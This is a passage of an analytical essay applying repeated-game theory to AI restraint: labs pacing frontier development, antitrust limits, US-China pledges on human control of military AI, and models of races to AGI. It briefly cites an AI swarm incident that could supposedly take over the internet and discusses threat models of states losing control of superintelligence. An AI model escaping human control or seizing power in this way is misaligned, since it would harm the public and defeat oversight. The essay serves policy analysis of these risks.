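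Amodei relies on rewards more than threats. In his November essay, he wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asked them to explain this to the companies they had turned down. He said those companies then became much more interested in the practice. If he is right, restraint attracts staff and sometimes customers. This raises the payoff of a company that holds back alone and makes defection less tempting even without retaliation.

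Amodei conceded that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic induces others to race when it races to the front to set an example. The recruiting effect seems most plausible for practices that require little sacrifice from a company, such as publishing a risk report. A rival seems less likely to give up months of progress to win over job candidates.

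The expected horizon is also short. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the entire internet. If companies expect automated research to produce something decisive within a year on average, the chance is 25% each quarter. With the insurers' payoffs and discount factor, restraint then survives only if rivals respond in the next quarter. If they take two quarters, restraint survives only if the quarterly chance is 23% or lower. METR's assessment took about a quarter, so rivals would have almost no time to read a report, agree on what it means and act on it.

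A faster pace also makes each quarter of delay more damaging. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the lead a firm can build in secret depends on how far its top speed exceeds the safe pace. If the top speed doubles from 1 to 2 while the safe pace stays at 0.5, the same delay produces three times the lead.

### Why the companies called for restraint

Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture has some basis. Amodei's June proposal would apply only above a threshold of computing power. This would spare the smallest developers, but a company trying to grow into a rival would eventually face costs that the leaders could easily afford. But the proposal would also let the government block Anthropic's own releases, which would be a large sacrifice to make for keeping out competitors.

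Berkowitz suggested that the companies may have feared a crackdown under rules written by others. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. The companies remained interested after the election. Amodei published a second essay in November with five principles for legislation, and OpenAI proposed its shared limits around the beginning of December. Their continued interest is evidence against an election-season manoeuvre, but weaker evidence against fear of regulation, since Congress was still considering new laws.

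There is also evidence of sincere concern. More than a thousand employees had asked for the means to slow down before the political pressure reached its peak. OpenAI paused twice, and Altman put off its stock market listing, saying that the company had too much safety work to do. AI shares fell after the declarations, so making them had some financial cost. But people who are sincerely worried can still run companies that need to stay ahead. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the end of September, and Anthropic was preparing its own listing at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion.

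These motives can coexist, and cooperation depends less on which of them is genuine than on how long each would last. A company that holds back because it fears regulation will do so only while the threat is real. One that fears a disaster will hold back until it stops believing in the danger or concludes that its rivals are going ahead anyway.

### Antitrust and what companies can do without an exemption

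Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". US antitrust courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, even for a good cause. In 1978 an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense. An agreement between AI developers to cap the computing power they use for training, or to delay their next models, could face the same objection.

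Altman replied that he welcomed a federal framework, but that OpenAI needed neither legislation nor an antitrust exemption before it addressed AI safety. He was right about much of what happened that autumn, since a company can decide on its own to pause, admit evaluators or publish its results. Companies that behave alike without agreeing to don't generally break antitrust law either. In theory, that is enough to sustain restraint in a repeated game, because each company can slow down, watch the others and speed up again if they do.

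This would probably be difficult in practice, since past cartels relied heavily on meetings and shared information. AI companies would need to agree on what counts as slow, how to measure it, and how to deal with a false alarm, and their lawyers are most likely to discourage those conversations. Altman's reply therefore covers restraint by each company separately, but Amodei's concern still applies to the agreement that would make such restraint last. A government could resolve the problem by setting the limits itself, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals.

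OpenAI's later proposal moves towards Amodei's position. Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the company called for limits on how far future systems can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate, and the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, and that common rules would remove this disadvantage. It did not specify where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

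OpenAI also decided to publish the history of its models' scores for perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately, and hopes this will give the industry a shared measure. If every developer published comparable scores, rivals could follow each other's progress without meeting or waiting for an evaluator. But much of what makes a model useful as a researcher comes from later training on tasks, which can improve its abilities without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore keep to an agreed score and still race, so OpenAI proposes using perplexity only alongside other tests.

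## The United States and China: human control of military decisions

Amodei's plan for AI companies left its last step, an understanding with China, to governments. Unlike companies, governments can also delegate military decisions to AI systems, including choosing targets, ordering strikes and deciding when to escalate. Restraint here means keeping people in charge of those decisions. If only one state does this, it may lose ships and aircraft to its faster rival. If neither does, neither gains a speed advantage, and their automated forces could turn a misread radar signal into a war before anyone stepped in.

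Some military decisions don't fit this prisoner's dilemma. A state gains little by letting an AI system decide when to launch nuclear weapons while its rival leaves that decision to people, because the rival could still retaliate. T is then probably below R, so each state would keep people in control if it trusted the other to do the same. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may gain more from delegating, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for that situation. Speed matters more in air defence, drone warfare and cyberattacks, so the temptation to delegate is stronger there.

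Neither state will go bankrupt, and each can expect to face the other for decades. With the usual payoffs and a discount rate of 3% a year, restraint would hold with a detection lag of up to 23 years. The main threat to this long horizon is a decisive shift in power, after which one side no longer has to fear the other. A 20% chance of such a shift each year would reduce that maximum to two years, even if the shift were equally likely to favour either side.

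### What the two governments have said

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The affirmation was a statement of principle, with no means of checking compliance.

Biden's successor, Donald Trump, received Xi in Washington in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the outcomes include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's text on the dialogue and the channel beside the Chinese version. The two are almost the same, and neither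 mentions human control.

The subject came up again when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). AsiaOne cites only Bessent's remarks and mentions no written text of the agreement. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

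Bessent described its scope in two ways. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general approved an air campaign and an AI system then picked and struck every target, that would break the first version but comply with the second, so a rival could not be sure that it had seen a defection. Similarly, AI companies can't defect from a pace that nobody has defined.

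Unless the Shenzhen agreement also exists in writing, the only promise of human control that both governments have made in writing covers the decision where a state probably has least to gain by defecting. One would expect this from the stage game. But Biden made that promise and Trump's government made the broader claim, so the difference may only reflect how the two administrations work.

### What each side can see

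Analysts can count ships and missile silos in satellite images, but the images don't show whether a person or a program decided to fire. A drone looks the same whichever one chose its target, and a software update could remove the person from that decision overnight.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI often work identically and share the same infrastructure, so inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies instead form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, that make military systems recognisable. A rival could then tell which systems are military, but not whether a person controls them.

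A force that responds to an attack faster than any person could has probably delegated the decision to AI. But rivals would see this mainly in a war, when it is too late for the threat of retaliation to deter anything, and a slow response in a peacetime exercise proves little. Spies, training manuals and staffing levels may reveal more, perhaps years later. Even a spy in the command centre might only see an officer approving each of the AI system's recommendations within seconds, like the insurance reviewer who signs whatever the summary suggests.

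The incident channel could prevent some false alarms. If a Chinese drone hit a US ship by mistake, a quick explanation might avert a counterattack. But a promise of human control makes that explanation awkward. The government responsible would have to either admit that its AI system acted alone or say that a person was in charge and accept responsibility for the strike, so it may prefer to say nothing.

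If one side discovered a breach, it could retaliate with trade measures as well as by delegating more of its own military decisions to AI. Tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce are still undecided ahead of Trump and Xi's next planned meeting, in Miami in mid-December. Access to advanced chips gives the US less leverage. It had tightened its chip restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and a threat to withhold chips deters little if China would be denied them anyway.

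### A model in which repetition makes rivalry worse

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, finds that repeated play can do harm, whereas in the cases so far it either helped restraint or failed to help it. The paper models the US and China on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In a single round, the two countries would produce the most economic growth by cooperating, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so they sabotage each other. Root then considers repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come from an AGI breakthrough, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse.

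A breakthrough weapon increases both the reward for getting ahead and the danger of falling behind. The possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes waiting riskier, because a state that holds back may be hit first.

The effect of repetition is more surprising. If the payoffs are the same in every round, repeating a prisoner's dilemma can't leave either player worse off than mutual defection, because each can guarantee at least that payoff by always defecting. Patience can only add better equilibria. For repetition to do harm, something has to carry over between rounds. For instance, sabotage might leave the victim weaker next year, or faster growth might pay for a larger arsenal. Winning one round then improves a state's chances in the next, and every extra round makes an early win more valuable. Root's result presumably depends on an assumption like this, which is more realistic for economies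 and arsenals than a fresh start every year.

An earlier RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), leaves this out of its model and reaches the opposite conclusion. In the model, two countries choose each round between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. AGI has a fixed probability of arriving in each round, and its arrival ends the game. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to get AGI first, but if AGI doesn't arrive, that country starts the next round no further ahead than before.

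Let p be the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. The first country to get it receives A and the other B, and x is the chance that the slower one is first. If either is accelerating when AGI arrives, both bear a cost c, which stands for disasters such as losing control of it. Until then, the countries earn the usual T, R, P and S in each round. With grim trigger, restraint is an equilibrium if:

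c + (R − P) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p) × (0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(T − P)

The left side is what a country gives up by defecting, which is safer AGI and better returns until it arrives. The right side is the gain from one round's head start. With A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.25 and c = 10, restraint can hold as long as the chance of AGI arriving is below 50% a round. If c is zero, that chance must be below about 21%. A single round would be a prisoner's dilemma with either value of c, so repetition helps here. Abraham and colleagues add that countries can punish acceleration only if they can detect it, which is a hard condition to meet for human control.

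### Why patience can favour aggression

In a 1996 article, the economists Stergios Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos showed that the shadow of the future can harm cooperation when rivals fight over resources that also help them in later fights. The more the future matters, the more a win today is worth, so the rivals put more effort into conflict.

James Fearon, a political scientist, found a related problem in bargaining in 1998. States have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. A long horizon makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also makes good terms more worth holding out for. Suppose the US and China could each get 3 a year from an agreement on military AI today. If one of them held out for a year, it would get only 1 that year, but then 3.5 a year forever. Holding out pays when:

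0.5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which gives δ ≥ 0.8

An impatient state signs today. Two patient states might both hold out and spend years without any agreement.

Patience can also make aggression itself more attractive. Suppose each state earns R = 3 a year while both keep people in charge of their forces. One of them could instead make a bid for dominance, using AI systems that act without human approval. The bid uses up everything the state would have earned in the first year. After that it has a 50% chance of dominating its rival forever, worth 8 a year, and a 50% chance of ending up in a permanent rivalry worth P = 1. The average is 4.5 a year, so the bid is at least as good as restraint when:

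4.5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 0.67

The table compares this bid with restraint and with ordinary defection against grim trigger.

| Discount factor | Mutual restraint | Ordinary defection | Bid for dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 40.5 |

Restraint is the best choice only for discount factors between 0.5 and 0.67. Below that range, an impatient state defects for the quick gain. Above it, a very patient state gambles on permanent victory. At 0.9, the threat of permanent punishment (grim trigger) doesn't help, because a state that wins has no reason to fear it.

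This depends on whether dominance is achievable. If the bid for dominance had less than a 29% chance of success, no amount of patience would make it worthwhile. The same would be true at a 50% chance of success if failure, perhaps after a nuclear exchange, left the state losing 2 or more a year forever.

In his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that nuclear weapons will keep the bid unattractive. He argues that AGI is unlikely to enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker could not test such a complex operation in real conditions and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from networks. A state far ahead in AI therefore still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, a long horizon should still favour restraint between the US and China. But Karl Mueller, another contributor,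 points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it might attack to prevent this.

### When knowledge accumulates

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager criticise earlier models of arms races for omitting part of the problem. Standard repeated games let players punish each other but leave out the arms and knowledge that persist from one period to the next. A 2011 model by Fearon included lasting stocks of arms but considered only equilibria in which states can't sustain cooperation by threatening punishment.

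Their own model combines the two. In each period, two states choose whether to do research, which can produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery may create transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a benefit and the loser a loss in every later period. Under the cooperative arrangement, the laggard stops its research, and the leader passes on one older discovery for each new one it makes. If either state breaks the deal, both race from then on.

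In one numerical example, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. If the leader is three ahead, it expects to win anyway and stops sharing. The discount factor is 0.95 throughout, so even patient states fail to cooperate when the gap is too small or too large.

Higher stakes can make this deal easier to sustain. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's loss from 4 a period to 1, cooperation was not possible at any gap, because the leader no longer feared losing enough to share anything. In the insurers' case, however, a larger prize made restraint harder, because neither insurer had anything to offer the other in return for it.

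The leader can't always pay the laggard in money instead of sharing knowledge. A laggard that accepts payments and does no research falls further behind, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal at the start. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the gap constant. The deal can sometimes survive even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing research in secret, because secret research is expensive and an accident would reveal it.

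The paper's main historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several countries that could have built a bomb within about a decade objected, and the final text of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. These countries were close enough to having a bomb that the two superpowers had reason to offer them something in return for signing, but not so close that they refused the offer.

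US policy towards China currently does the opposite. Bessent argued that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he thought China was probably many years behind in chips. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that feels this secure may not share. Competition over AI is also hard to separate from the agreement on human involvement, though Bessent said the two were unrelated. As military AI gets faster, a state loses more by waiting for a person to decide, so competition over capability increases the temptation to break the agreement.

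### Shared fear of losing control

Fear of a common disaster could outweigh these pressures. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions made by people who want the US to race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. These people assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and want to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat a great power's military would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Rivals who expected such a system might attack before it was finished. Even if the project succeeded, it could concentrate so much power within the US that American democracy would not survive.

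A state that accepts this argument would rather see both sides hold back than race, and will race only if it expects its rival to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In the example from Abraham and colleagues' model, a single round also becomes a trust dilemma once the shared cost c exceeds 20. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium even without patience or punishment, but mutual acceleration remains one too. Root likewise finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model includes the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

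*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the case against relying on this fear. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits can expect to survive, because its rival fears retaliation. If a first strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy, costs I to launch and brings damage D if it fails, it pays only when the prize is worth more than:

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize has to exceed about 12 if the strike is 90% likely to disarm the enemy, but 910 if it is 10% likely. The paper assumes that the loser of a race to AGI cannot retaliate in this way. If the leader's system works, the leader dominates the follower completely, and if the leader loses control of it, both are ruined. A state therefore can't protect itself by waiting, so it may race despite the danger.

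The two arguments are compatible because one concerns restraint by a single state and the other restraint by both. A state that can't protect itself by waiting has more reason to want an agreement that binds its rival. The disagreement is over whether anyone could verify such an agreement. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, the conditions under which verification has worked before. Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" seems closer to the present situation, in which companies develop the most capable models and sell them to the public.

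Fear of losing control also restrains some kinds of military delegation more than others. An AI-guided drone that hits the wrong target mostly harms the people near it, so neither government has much selfish reason to give up the advantage of speed. Accidental escalation to nuclear war would harm both countries, which gives each a reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons whatever the other does. But the 2024 statement covers only the decision to use them, so it would be satisfied even if a president had ten minutes to decide how to respond to an AI system's mistaken warning of an attack.
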